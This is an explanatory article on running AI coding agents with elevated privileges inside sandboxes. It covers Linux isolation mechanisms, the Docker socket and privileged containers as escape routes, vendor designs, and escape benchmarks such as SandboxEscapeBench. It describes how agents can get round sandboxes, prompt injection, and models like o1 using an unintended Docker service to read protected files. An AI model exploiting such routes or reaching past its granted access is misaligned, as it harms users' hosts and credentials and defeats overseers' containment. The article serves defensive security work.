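# Elevated privileges for AI agents: building, testing and administering from inside a sandbox

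## What keeps an agent contained, and what does privilege change?

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a command line, over many steps. Because it chooses its commands as it works and may choose a bad one, developers often run those commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that separates them from the host, which is the rest of the machine, including its files, credentials and other workloads. Elevated privileges are permissions that ordinary programs don't have, such as permission to attach disks, reconfigure networks or start other isolated environments. Agents need these permissions for some of their most useful work, but the same permissions can let them get around the sandbox's restrictions.

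A developer might ask an agent to change a web service, package it and test it against a real database. Packaging the service means building an image, the packaged file system from which containers start. Testing it means starting two containers, one for the service and one for the database. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the build command fails because, as Anthropic documents, Docker does not work inside the sandbox around the agent's shell commands. Docker is a widely used system for building and running containers. Anthropic's remedy is to exempt Docker commands from the sandbox, so they run with the user's full access. Another quick fix is to open the Docker socket, the local channel through which programs send commands to Docker's container engine (the service that builds images and starts containers). Anthropic warns that this "effectively grants access to the host system".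 Both fixes let the test run, but they also give the agent a way around its sandbox.

### What a sandbox enforces

OpenAI defines a sandbox as a constrained execution environment in which the operating system launches a command with reduced permissions and every process descended from that command inherits the limits. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its coding agent, Codex, starts with network access off and, on a developer's own machine, can typically touch only the current project. By default, sandboxed commands in Anthropic's Claude Code can write to the project and a temporary directory, and a proxy checks each network destination against a list. But these commands can read nearly the whole computer, including credential files, unless the user forbids it.

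Both agents also have approval rules, which are separate from isolation. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* explains that approval rules decide whether an action runs, while isolation limits what it can reach once it does. Approval is based largely on the text of a command, which may do more than its name suggests, but isolation restricts the running process regardless. *How we contain Claude across products*, an Anthropic engineering post from May 2026, reports that users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more.

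Many people run agents without a sandbox. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a paper that presents a sandbox for Apple computers, reports an informal survey of 68 users of coding agents in which fewer than 40% ran their agents in one.

### The parts of a Linux container

The kernel is the core of an operating system and has full power over the machine. A program cannot open a file or send data over a network by itself, so it makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The kernel checks the program's permissions and carries out the request if they allow it. Unix systems traditionally exempted root, the administrator account with user number 0, from all the kernel's permission checks.

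A Linux container is a group of processes that share the host's kernel. Several kernel mechanisms, each with its own purpose, together restrict what those processes can see and do.

Namespaces control what a process can see. According to the Linux manual page *namespaces(7)*, a namespace wraps a global resource so that the processes inside appear to have their own instance of it. Linux has eight kinds, including those for process numbers, network devices, host names and mount points (the places where file systems join the directory tree). A process in a container cannot list the host's other processes because they do not exist in its namespace. Creating a namespace requires privilege, except that since Linux 3.8 an unprivileged process can create a user namespace, which lets it be root inside the namespace and an ordinary user outside it.

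Control groups limit how much memory, processor time and disk traffic the processes can use, which stops one container from using up what the rest of the machine needs. Docker points out that they don't help prevent one container from accessing another's data, so they matter less here than the other mechanisms.

Since version 2.2, Linux has divided root's authority into separate powers called Linux capabilities. A web server that must listen on a port below 1024, which Linux reserves for privileged programs, can have the one Linux capability for that purpose and otherwise run as an ordinary user. Some Linux capabilities are much broader than others. CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which a program needs to mount a file system, also covers disk quotas, swap space, the administrative functions of many device drivers, the creation of most namespaces and many other operations. The manual page *capabilities(7)*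 says it "can plausibly be called 'the new root'". It is this broad partly because kernel developers wanted to keep the number of Linux capabilities manageable, and the present format has room for only 64, so they added new features to it. Later versions of Linux gave performance monitoring and a few other functions their own Linux capabilities, but CAP_SYS_ADMIN still covers them.

Docker starts a container with a short list of Linux capabilities and withholds the rest, so root in an ordinary container cannot mount file systems or add code to the kernel by loading modules.

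System-call filters work one level lower. Secure computing mode (seccomp) lets an administrator specify which system calls a process may make. Docker's default filter disables around 44 of more than 300 calls, and Docker describes it as "moderately protective". A stricter filter breaks more programs. A filter also doesn't protect against flaws in the calls it permits. The documentation for Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, acknowledges this limit in *Linux kernel security constraints for Pods and containers*.

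The last mechanism is mandatory access rules, which the administrator sets and a confined program cannot override. AppArmor attaches a profile to a program that lists the files, network access and Linux capabilities it may use, and either blocks violations or only reports them. SELinux does a similar job, but its rules refer to labels on processes and files, while AppArmor's refer to file paths. Most Linux systems include one or the other.

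### What root and privileged containers weaken

An agent that becomes root inside an ordinary container gets past the usual file-permission checks, but the container's other restrictions still apply. Docker leaves user namespaces off by default. Unless the administrator turns them on, root in the container has the same user ID as root on the host, so file permissions don't protect host directories shared with the container.

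The engine starts a privileged container with most of its restrictions switched off. The container receives every Linux capability. According to Kubernetes, it also runs without a seccomp filter, ignores any AppArmor profile, and counts as unconfined under SELinux.

| Mechanism | What it limits | Root in an ordinary container | Privileged container |
|---|---|---|---|
| Namespaces | What processes see | Remain | Remain, but root has powers that reach past them |
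| Control groups | What processes consume | Remain | Remain |
| Linux capabilities | Which of root's powers apply | Short default list | All of them |
| seccomp | Which system calls work | Default filter, where the engine applies one | No filter |
| AppArmor or SELinux | Which files and resources are open | Default rules, where the host has them | No effective confinement |

The remaining namespaces provide little protection. A namespace can give a container its own host name or process list, but the container still shares the host's kernel, and powers such as loading kernel modules act on that kernel.

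Running a container as privileged removes restrictions on it, but how much power it gains depends on who started it. Red Hat notes that if the engine is rootless (runs without root on the host), a privileged container has no more power than the user who launched it. It still cannot, for example, listen on a port that the kernel denies to that user.

### Three places for the boundary

All these mechanisms are code in the host's kernel, which also handles the container's system calls. A flaw in that kernel can allow an escape, in which code in the container gains access to the host or other workloads that the sandbox should deny. Moving the boundary changes which software has to fail before an escape can happen.

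One alternative is a user-space kernel, a program that runs on the host without kernel privileges and sits between the container and the host's kernel. The usual example, gVisor, intercepts the container's system calls and handles most of them itself, so malicious code has to defeat gVisor first and even then has only limited access to the real kernel. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* reports almost no slowdown for pure computation, a twofold slowdown for simple system calls, and a 10- to 200-fold slowdown in the worst cases of opening and closing many files, as software builds do.

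The other alternative is a virtual machine, which has its own kernel. The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, uses processor features to keep them separate from the host. A flaw in the guest's kernel (the one inside the virtual machine) does not directly compromise the host, because an attacker must also get through the hypervisor or the software that emulates disks and network cards. Those layers can be attacked too, so Anthropic declines to call virtual machines automatically more secure than gVisor. MicroVMs are small, fast-starting virtual machines that emulate few devices, which leaves less to attack. Firecracker, one such system, can start a machine in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory.

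The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes* calls the microVM boundary "materially stronger" than a container's. Prasakis agrees, but leaves open how a microVM compares with Seatbelt, the policy-based sandbox that Apple's kernel enforces. Anthropic uses different methods for different products. It runs code for its chat service in gVisor containers on its own servers, confines Claude Code's commands with the operating system's own sandbox on the user's machine, and built Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, around a full virtual machine. Its choices depended partly on the users, because office workers, unlike programmers, usually cannot judge whether a shell command deserves an exception.

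For an agent that needs privilege, the location of the boundary matters more than speed or convenience. A container runs on the host's kernel, so root inside it has some power over the software that confines it. Root in a virtual machine controls the guest's kernel, but the hypervisor is still outside. When Anthropic designed Cowork's virtual machine, it counted six main isolation mechanisms. Two sit outside the guest's kernel and would still work if the agent became root inside. The other four would not, and Anthropic kept them minimal.

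### Three reasons to contain an agent

The first reason is simple error. An agent may mistake a shared database for a test copy, or delete something it wrongly thought was its own.

The second is prompt injection, in which text in something an agent reads, such as a web page or a file in a code repository, makes it follow someone else's instructions. Training reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that in one benchmark, attackers' success rate against its model Claude Opus 4.7 was about 0.1% on single attempts, but 5 or 6% when they had a hundred attempts and could adapt.

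The third is the agent's own pursuit of a goal by means nobody intended, which requires no malice or secret aim. An agent trying to make a test pass may treat a restriction as an obstacle and use a credential it finds. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, including ways around restrictions. Better models may therefore reduce the first problem but worsen the third.

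Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes an overeager agent from one with a goal of its own, but prescribes blocking the action in every case. The post describes a classifier, a second model that reviews actions before they run. It let through 17% of 52 real examples of overeager behaviour. The classifier is worth having, but it is not enough on its own to protect the host.

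The same boundary must serve for all three reasons, since nobody can tell in advance which will produce the next bad command. Prasakis calls the reason an agent turns hostile "immaterial" and assumes an adversary with full privileges inside the sandbox. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) take a similar position in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. They compare the model to the user in classic operating-system security, an untrusted actor whose every request something else must check. They examined four general-purpose assistants, not coding agents, and found that all four enforced file access at the same privilege level as the code that processes input, which means that compromising that code also compromises the check.

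The assumption is harsh for an agent that has only misread a folder name. But a boundary that withstands a determined intruder also stops that kind of mistake, and the reverse is not necessarily true.

### The operation and the authority

A task needs a particular operation, such as mounting a file system, listening on a low port or starting a container. The administrator gives the program a grant, which carries authority, meaning everything the holder can do with the grant and everything the holder can do it to. Sometimes that authority is nearly limited to the operation needed. The Linux capability for low ports, for example, permits little besides listening on them. But a program that needs to mount a single file system receives all of CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which permits much more than mounting.

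The questions to ask of any privileged task are therefore what operation it needs and what the grant gives the agent authority over.

The agent with the web service needs to unpack some files, run build commands in a new file system and start two groups of processes that can reach each other. None of this involves the developer's credentials or anyone else's containers. But the Docker engine normally runs as root, and whoever controls it can share any host directory with a container, up to the entire file system. Docker's *Advanced configurations* therefore reserves socket access for cases where the user fully trusts the code the agent is working with. Exempting a single Docker command from the sandbox may give the agent just as much access, because the command that starts a project's containers takes its instructions from a file in the project directory. Anthropic cautions that the agent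 can write that file and then run it outside the sandbox.

Network rules have the same gap. Anthropic used to think of its list of permitted domains as a filter on destinations, but now regards each entry as granting access to every function reachable through that domain. For example, a rule that lets an agent download from a site may also let it upload files there.

Under the old security rule of least privilege, a program should get only the access its task requires. The rule is easy to follow for files, because an administrator can share a directory read-only or not share it. Linux seldom divides its privileged operations that finely, so someone usually has to build a way to grant only the part a task needs.

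## Which tasks need more than an ordinary sandbox allows?

Image builds, integration tests and infrastructure work can each fail in an ordinary sandbox for a different reason. An image build needs some of root's powers over the files that go into the image. Integration tests, which check a program together with the databases and other services it uses, have to start those services or at least connect to them. Infrastructure work needs credentials for systems elsewhere, but almost no power over the local machine.

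### A three-line image build

A Dockerfile is a text file of instructions for building an image. This one packages a small Python program:

```
FROM debian:13
RUN apt-get update && apt-get install -y python3
COPY --chown=1000:1000 . /srv/app
```

The first line names a base image, here a minimal Debian Linux system. The second installs Python. The third copies the project into the image and makes user number 1000 the owner of the copied files.

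For the first line, the builder downloads the base image from a registry, a server that stores images. This requires only network access. The image arrives as one or more layers, which are archives that record the user number of each file's owner. Most of the files belong to root and a few to other accounts. Linux lets a process give a file to another user only if the process has the capability CAP_CHOWN, so when an ordinary user unpacks the archive, that user ends up owning everything. To preserve the right owners on disk, the builder needs CAP_CHOWN, but only over the image's files. A user namespace can provide this capability for a range of user numbers that the administrator sets aside.

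The builder then combines the layers into one directory tree. Docker normally does this by mounting an overlay file system, which presents several directories as one and stores any changes in the top one. Mounting requires CAP_SYS_ADMIN, a very broad Linux capability, but since Linux 5.11 a process can mount an overlay even if it holds that capability only inside its own user namespace. A builder can also skip the mount and copy the files into a plain directory, which takes more time and disk space.

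Only the second line needs something like root. Debian's package manager writes to system directories, creates accounts and runs installation scripts, so it needs root's powers over all the files involved. It doesn't need access to the host's disks or network settings, or the ability to load kernel modules. Root inside a user namespace is enough for most packages, but a few fail because their scripts try to do things a user namespace forbids, such as creating device files. The package manager also has to reach Debian's servers, which an ordinary network rule can allow.

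The change of owner in the third line may not need CAP_CHOWN or any other privilege. The finished layer is an archive, so the builder can record 1000 as the owner in it without changing the owner of any file on disk. The owner on disk would matter only if a later line ran a program as user 1000, because the kernel would then check that program's access to the files.

After each line that changes files, the builder packs the changes into a new layer and computes a checksum, which requires only ordinary reading and writing. Publishing the image means uploading the layers to a registry, which requires a credential but no kernel privileges. A token that can write to one repository would be enough, but build tools commonly use the developer's saved login, which may cover everything the developer can publish.

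No step in this build needs root on the host. Agents usually get it anyway, because Docker's standard builder is part of an engine that normally runs as root. An agent that is given the builder also gets the engine. Rootless build tools avoid this but have their own limits.

### Tests that start other programs

Testcontainers is a library that lets a test start the services it needs. If a test uses the ClickHouse database, for example, the library has the container engine download ClickHouse's image and start a container. It waits until the database accepts connections, gives the test the database's address and removes the container afterwards. Because the library runs inside the test program, that program needs access to the Docker socket. Docker Compose does a similar job from a project file that lists the containers, their networks and their storage, but someone has to run a Docker command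 to start them.

A service such as a database is an ordinary program that needs only some files, a port and perhaps a private network shared with the program under test. According to Anthropic's documentation, a command in Claude Code's sandbox on Linux can listen on a port and reach servers that it started itself. An agent could therefore, in principle, install and run a database there without a container. Developers prefer containers because the image fixes the version and configuration.

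Losing that fixed version can put a project at risk. In *Auto-review, sandbox and the Docker*, a thread on the forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, a developer described projects whose tools all run in containers. The agent had instructions to use Docker, but the sandbox hid Docker from it, which protected the host, so the agent turned to the host's own tools. Some tools were missing there and others were the wrong version. The agent then tried to change the project's dependencies to match the versions it had found.

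Moving the agent to the vendor's servers doesn't automatically help. In *Background Agent Docker in Docker*, a developer wanted one of Cursor's cloud agents to run a Python test suite that used Testcontainers to start ClickHouse. Docker would not run inside the agent's environment, and the developer found no way to make the container privileged. In *Cloud agents with docker-compose*, another developer could not install Docker to start a MySQL database and a PHP server. The reply was that Cursor's cloud agents don't come with Docker and that the project has to supply a custom environment.

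Some tests only need to connect to a service that is already running. In *Cursor agent is unable to run terminal commands that connect to Docker containers*, a developer reported that an agent testing a Ruby on Rails application found "no local MySQL", although the same command worked in the developer's own terminal. The database was in a container, and turning the sandbox off didn't fix the problem, so the sandbox may not have been the cause. Claude Code's sandbox would produce the same symptom, though, because Anthropic's documentation says that by default a sandboxed command cannot connect directly to a server on the user's machine outside the sandbox.

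When a test needs one local port, Claude Code's remedies give it much more access than it needs. On a Mac, the user can allow local connections, but this opens every port on the machine. Anthropic warns that a service without a password, such as a debugger, could then act for the command outside the sandbox. On Linux that setting has no effect, and Anthropic advises running the whole command outside the sandbox, which gives it the user's full access.

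Benchmarks for coding agents also depend on containers, but the agent being tested may need no extra privilege. SWE-bench gives a model a bug report from an open-source Python project and runs the project's tests on the model's fix. Each task has its own container image because the tasks come from various projects and versions, which need different dependencies. The program that runs the benchmark starts the containers, so the agent can work inside one without controlling the container engine. If a researcher asks an agent to run the benchmark, that agent does need to control the engine, because it has to start a container for every task.

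### Tests that need devices or a kernel

Software for virtual private networks usually creates a virtual network device. This requires the Linux capability for network administration, CAP_NET_ADMIN, and access to the device file through which programs create such devices. A process can be given that capability for its own network namespace alone, without any control over the host's network. Some programs can also run without the device. Cursor's *Cloud Environment Setup* explains that Tailscale, which connects machines into a private network, doesn't work in its default mode on Cursor's cloud machines, and recommends a mode in which Tailscale handles the traffic itself. The agent can then reach private services such as a database, but the machine can't relay other machines' traffic to the internet, so this mode isn't enough for an agent that is testing the relay.

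Some packaging tools need a complete Linux system with its background services. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* names two, Snapcraft and Rockcraft, that don't work in standard Docker containers. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, has an experimental option for them that uses LXC, a container system designed to run a whole operating system.

Tests that start virtual machines, such as those that run an Android app in an emulator, need the processor's virtualization features. Linux offers these through a single device file, which the administrator can give an ordinary user access to. If the sandbox is a virtual machine, its hypervisor must also make the features available inside it. Otherwise the inner machine must emulate a processor in software, which is much slower.

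An agent that tests its own kernel module needs control of a kernel, because a module runs with the kernel's full privileges and the Linux capability that permits loading one has no restricted form. A disposable virtual machine is the sensible place for such tests, since it has its own kernel and the agent doesn't need control of the host's.

### Infrastructure work needs credentials

An agent that manages infrastructure typically uses tools like kubectl, which sends commands to a Kubernetes cluster, and Terraform, which creates cloud resources from a written description. On the local machine, these are ordinary programs that read files and send web requests. Anthropic lists both among the commands that may need to write outside the project directory, and recommends allowing writes to the specific directory they need rather than running them outside the sandbox. But on a Mac, Terraform and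 Google's cloud tool may fail to verify the servers they contact when they run inside the sandbox. One remedy Anthropic gives is to run them outside it, with the user's full access and the tools' stored credentials.

Even in a perfect sandbox, an agent can delete a production database if its credentials allow it. Cursor lets its cloud agents take on a role in Amazon's cloud, AWS, without storing a permanent key. The role's credentials expire after an hour, so a thief could use them only briefly. The expiry restricts the agent less, because Cursor renews the credentials when the agent wakes. The agent's access therefore depends mainly on the permissions that the customer gives the role.

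OpenAI's cloud version of Codex is stricter. As of 7 June 2026, it made a project's secrets available only during environment setup and removed them before the agent started work. A setup script can therefore download a private package, but the agent can't use the same secrets to change a cloud account. This suits software development but rules out much of infrastructure management.

For agents on the user's own machine, Cursor's *Run Modes* includes sample instructions that require approval for every AWS command and every command that modifies Kubernetes resources. These plain-English instructions guide a classifier, which Cursor acknowledges can make mistakes, so they are a weaker safeguard than a credential that lacks the permission.

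### How coding agents treat Docker commands

According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, as of 5 December 2026, agents "often need to build images, run containers, and use Docker Compose". Docker makes a sandbox product for this purpose and doesn't give a figure for how often the need arises. Cursor reports using Docker in its own cloud agents for projects that run many services. These accounts and the forum threads show that some real projects have this need, but not what share of them do.

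As of 21 October 2026, Claude Code's sandbox was off by default, and when it was on, Docker commands needed an exemption from it. The exemption matches the text of the command, so it doesn't cover a script that calls Docker internally, and Docker still fails. A Testcontainers suite may contain no Docker command at all, because the test program contacts the Docker engine directly. To run the suite, a developer would have to exempt the whole test command or open the Docker socket to everything in the sandbox. Claude can also offer to retry a failed command outside the sandbox. Depending on the mode, the user or a classifier decides whether to allow the retry, or it runs without a check. An administrator can disable retries.

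Codex can keep the Docker command inside its sandbox and give it access to Docker's socket. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, as of 2 July 2026 this feature was in beta, and the user had to allow the socket explicitly. OpenAI calls it a "local escape hatch" to use sparingly. Alternatively, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox* as of 5 June 2026, a rule can allow chosen commands to run outside the sandbox, ask the user about them or forbid them. OpenAI says such rules are often better than widening the sandbox. With Docker, though, a command allowed by either method uses the same engine, and a rule that checks how a command begins doesn't limit what the engine does afterwards.

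In Cursor's recommended mode, as of October 2026, commands that need privileged operations cannot use the local sandbox. A classifier reviews them, and those it approves run on the host. If it blocks one, the agent can try something else or ask the user. An undated reply in the forum thread about the wrong tool versions confirmed that no setting gives the sandbox itself access to Docker. Cursor's cloud agents have their own machines and never ask for approval. As of 29 October 2026, they supported Docker, but it ran inside another container layer. Cursor says simple setups usually work but complex ones need extra configuration.

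Gemini CLI can use Docker to create its sandbox. As of 20 August 2026, Google had documented how users can approve extra file or network access for a single command, but had given no specific rule for Docker commands that the agent issues. Google also documented that developers who run Gemini CLI itself in a container and want the sandbox have to share the host's Docker socket with that container, because Gemini CLI needs the host's Docker engine to start the sandbox. This gives the outer container control of the engine that is supposed to confine the agent.

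GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works in a separate, short-lived environment. As of 26 July 2026, GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment* said that a project could define services in the setup job that runs before the agent starts. Services are containers that GitHub's automation system runs alongside a job, so a project can have its database ready without the agent having to start it. This works for a fixed set of services, but not for tests that start new containers as they run. On 2 June, GitHub (2026) also released a public preview of two other options, a hosted Linux sandbox and a local one. The local one restricts access to files, the network and system functions, according to GitHub's *About cloud and local sandboxes*.

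Docker argues in *A New Approach for Coding Agent Safety* (2025) that sandboxes enforced by the operating system are the wrong long-term design, because they enclose only the agent's process and not the environment it needs, so the agent keeps asking for access to the host. The documentation of Claude Code and Cursor supports this for Docker commands. Docker's other example, installing packages, is less convincing, since Claude Code's sandbox can download packages once the user allows the server that hosts them. Running the agent on a separate machine removes most of the requests, but a project's source code and credentials may have to move there too.

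### Least privilege for each task

The least privilege in this table is what the operation itself requires. Existing tools can't always work with so little.

| Task | Operation | Least privilege that suffices | Usual over-grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpack a base image | Create files with their recorded owners | Power to change owners inside a user namespace | An engine that runs as root on the host |
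| Install packages in an image | Run a program as root in a new file system | Root inside a user namespace, for most packages | An engine that runs as root on the host |
| Copy files and set their owner | Write files and an owner number into an archive | Permission to read the project | An engine that runs as root on the host |
| Publish an image | Upload layers to a registry | A token for one repository | The developer's saved login |
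| Test against a running database | Connect to one port | Access to that port | Every local port, or no sandbox |
| Run tests that start services | Start, connect and remove a few containers | Control of those containers only | The host's Docker socket |
| Work on a benchmark task | Edit and test code in a prepared container | No added privilege for the agent | The host's Docker socket |
| Test private-network software | Create a virtual network device | Network administration in its own namespace, and one device file | A privileged container |
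| Test a kernel module | Load code into a kernel | Control of a disposable virtual machine | A privileged container on the host's kernel |
| Run a virtual machine | Use the processor's virtualization features | Access to one device file | A privileged container |
| Manage cloud resources | Send authenticated requests | A short-lived credential limited to those resources | The developer's own credentials |

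## What does an agent gain from the Docker socket or a privileged container?

Developers who want an agent to use Docker usually either give it access to the host's Docker socket or run it in a privileged container, often so that it can start a second container engine there. The socket lets the agent direct a service that has more power than the agent, while a privileged container gives much of that power to the agent itself. If the host's engine runs as root on an ordinary Linux machine, either shortcut lets the agent take over the host.

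### A service with more power than its caller

Norm Hardy described the underlying problem in his 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. His example was a compiler on a commercial computer that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory held the company's billing file. Users could tell the compiler which file to write its debugging output to. One user named the billing file, which users had no permission to change, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission. Hardy's remedy was to require users to supply permission to write to a file along with its name, so that the compiler would not use its own permissions on their behalf.

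The Docker engine is a deputy of this kind, but it doesn't have to be tricked, because by default it treats any program that can reach its socket as an administrator. It will share a directory with a container without checking whether the requesting program could open that directory itself. AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026), a post about a sandbox tool for agents, calls the equivalence between socket access and root "one of the classics of container security". The tool's developer therefore turned Docker access off by default and added a warning.

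Restricting the agent's process doesn't restrict the Docker engine. If the sandbox forbids writing outside the project, the kernel applies that rule to the agent's process and all its descendants. But when the agent asks Docker for a container, its process only sends a message. The engine's services start the container, so the container's processes descend from them and don't inherit the agent's restrictions. The kernel can allow or refuse the agent's connection to the socket, but it doesn't interpret the messages that follow. It therefore can't allow a container that runs a test database and refuse one that mounts the host's files.

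Some developers share the socket with a container as read-only, which provides almost no protection. The setting stops the container from deleting or replacing the socket file, but it doesn't restrict the commands the container sends through the socket.

On a Mac, Docker Desktop runs the engine in a Linux virtual machine, so an agent that controls the engine becomes root in that machine and not on the Mac. But Docker Desktop also shares the user's files with the virtual machine so that developers can use their project directories in containers. The agent may therefore gain access to those files, which for a developer often include the keys to servers and cloud accounts.

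### What a privileged container hands over

An agent in a privileged container can act on the host without going through another program. Docker lifts most of the container's restrictions and gives it access to all the host's devices, including the disks. The container still starts with its own file system, but root inside it can mount the host's disks and reach the files on them.

An agent with the Docker socket can ask the engine for a privileged container, so withholding privileged mode from that agent's own container achieves little.

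### Three coding agents and one Docker service

In *One Docker socket to rule them all*, Lisichkin (2026) reported that Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could all reach a Docker service outside their sandboxes and use it to read and change files in the user's home directory. The article appeared in July in a series from Pillar Security, which sells security products for AI agents. All three sandboxes blocked any operation their developers hadn't specifically allowed. They stopped the agent's own process from writing outside the project, but they didn't control what Docker did for the agent.

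The finding applied only to Macs with Docker Desktop where the user had turned on network access for the sandbox. That setting was needed because macOS treats a connection to a local socket as a network operation. Lisichkin's demonstrations gave the agents explicit instructions. The article argues that hidden instructions in a project's documentation would work as well. This is plausible given how prompt injection works, but the article doesn't report how often an agent would follow such instructions.

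Lisichkin reports that the three vendors responded differently. Cursor rated the problem as high severity, agreed that use of the Docker socket belonged outside the sandbox, and released a fix. OpenAI agreed that Codex's behaviour was unintended and paid for the report, but it classified the problem as informational because it depended on the user's configuration and environment, and declined to give it an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. The Gemini CLI team didn't consider it a bug, because Google's documentation already described the risk. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), Pillar's overview of the series, lists the finding as fixed, but the only advisory it cites for it is Cursor's.

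This is arguably a documented choice. The user installed Docker, started it and turned on network access. Docker's documentation warns that controlling the engine is equivalent to controlling the machine, and a sandbox can't protect users from every powerful service they run. Some users also want their agents to have Docker, and blocking the socket would break their work.

But a user who turns on network access probably expects the agent to download packages, not to gain write access to the home directory. The sandbox still appears to confine writes to the project, so the user has little reason to suspect otherwise. Documentation can inform the user's choice only if the setting has some visible connection to the risk.

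OpenAI partly answers this objection by pointing out that Codex's current permission system blocks the socket unless the user allows it. Lisichkin's account of the Codex test mentions only the general network setting, so he and OpenAI may be describing different versions of the system. It is fair to call a separate setting for the Docker socket a documented choice if it is off by default and carries a clear warning. A general network setting that also opens the socket is better described as a flaw, and Cursor's fix suggests that a vendor can correct it.

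Cohen and colleagues argue that blocking file writes while leaving such a service within reach only moves the sandbox's boundary to the service's interface. Most of their series is about a related weakness, in which an agent writes project files that other programs later run outside the sandbox.

Withholding the socket also fails if the agent has another route to the engine. Docker Desktop had such a flaw, CVE-2025-9074, which Docker fixed in version 4.44.3 in August 2025. A container could send commands to the engine over Docker's internal network without authenticating, even if nobody had shared the socket with it. Enhanced Container Isolation, an optional setting that strengthens the boundary around containers, didn't prevent this. A malicious container could control other containers, start new ones and, on some Windows computers, read and change the host's files with the user's permissions.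 Until users installed the fix, an agent in an ordinary container could have had much the same authority as one given the socket on purpose.

### How often models get out

Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have measured how well models exploit these openings. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, March 2026) introduced their benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, which they later updated with newer models.

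Each of its 18 tasks places a model in a container with a weakness that the researchers planted. The container runs inside a virtual machine, so a model that escapes the container is still confined. The model succeeds only if it reads a secret text stored in the virtual machine's file system, outside the container. All the weaknesses are of known types, and the researchers checked that each task could be solved.

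The benchmark's conditions favour the attacker. The models had a command line and, in most tasks, root inside the container. Their instructions told them that they were in a container, that they should escape, and that the security exercise was authorised. Nobody monitored or resisted them. Escapes from the virtual machine were out of scope. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model can escape from a badly configured or outdated container, not whether it would try to during ordinary work.

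A security expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5, mostly by how long an experienced professional would need, and two other experts rated them independently as a check. The three tasks at level 1 are a privileged container, an exposed Docker socket and a container that can write to the host's configuration directory. The expert estimated less than ten minutes for each. This table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, from the updated results:

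| Level | Tasks | Typical weakness | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Privileged container, exposed Docker socket | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | One very broad Linux capability, an overpowered Kubernetes account | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 7 | Other dangerous Linux capabilities, known runtime and kernel flaws | 41% | 41% | 86% |
| 4 | 2 | Known Kubernetes flaws | 0% | 0% | 30% |
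| 5 | 3 | Harder known kernel and runtime flaws | 0% | 14% | 87% |
| All | 18 | | 49% | 52% | 84% |

Even weak models easily escaped through an exposed Docker socket or from a privileged container. Of the 13 models in the updated results, 12 escaped through the socket on every attempt, and GPT-5 nano did so in three of five. Eleven of the 13 escaped from the privileged container every time. In its summary of the first results, AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* notes that such configurations easily arise in developer tools and quickly built prototypes.

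Giving a container one broad Linux capability instead of full privileged mode may stop a weaker model from escaping, but it did not stop the stronger models tested. In one level 2 task, the container has CAP_SYS_ADMIN. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 always escaped from it, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini never did.

Marchand and colleagues give two overall figures for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.49 and 56%, which seem to conflict. The first is the share of attempts that succeeded in the original results. It is 0.52 in the updated table, which covers a slightly different set of attempts. The paper describes 56% as a share of samples, a word it otherwise uses for single attempts, but the figure matches the share of tasks the model solved at least once, 10 of 18. A task solved in two of five attempts raises the second measure more than the first.

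The distinction also matters for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, less than five months after it released Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview solved every task at least once, so the researchers say it saturates the benchmark, but it succeeded in 84% of individual attempts. In all 14 of its failures, it crashed its own sandbox while trying to break out. The researchers counted these attempts as failures because a crash would also end a real attack and would probably attract attention.

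Part of the improvement came from letting the models use more tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The earlier models could use 2.5 million tokens on each attempt, and the newer ones could use 100 million. Marchand and colleagues found that success rose steadily as the limit increased. The higher limit can't explain all of the improvement, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had the same limit as Mythos Preview and succeeded in only about two-thirds of attempts. In the original tests, many attempts cost only about a dollar.

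A model can use an exposed Docker engine without being told to escape its container. Marchand and colleagues cite a case from OpenAI's 2024 report on its model o1. During a security exercise, o1 found a Docker service that the evaluators had exposed by mistake and used it to read protected files. Here a model took a route its evaluators hadn't intended, but it already had a hacking task, so the case doesn't show what an agent would do while fixing a web page. Sysdig, a cloud security company, has also observed an AI-driven intruder using a Docker socket to get from a container to its host.

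### Containers with nothing left open

Every task in SandboxEscapeBench contains a planted weakness, so its results can't show how a properly configured and updated container would fare. A smaller test by the security company Escape included that comparison. *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026), a sponsored Help Net Security article by Escape research scientist Arnaud Fanthomme, describes 63 runs by four Claude models in 11 containers. Nine containers had a misconfiguration and two were hardened, one using the standard Linux runtime and the other gVisor, the user-space kernel. The models knew that they had to reach a file on the host, but not whether or how their container was misconfigured.

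Claude Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5 escaped from the first eight misconfigured containers, and Opus 5.5 also escaped from the ninth. Haiku, the cheapest model, escaped from five of the eight, including the privileged container and the one with the exposed Docker socket. Each escape took less than four minutes and cost less than 30 cents. According to Help Net Security, no model escaped from either of the two hardened containers in any of the tests.

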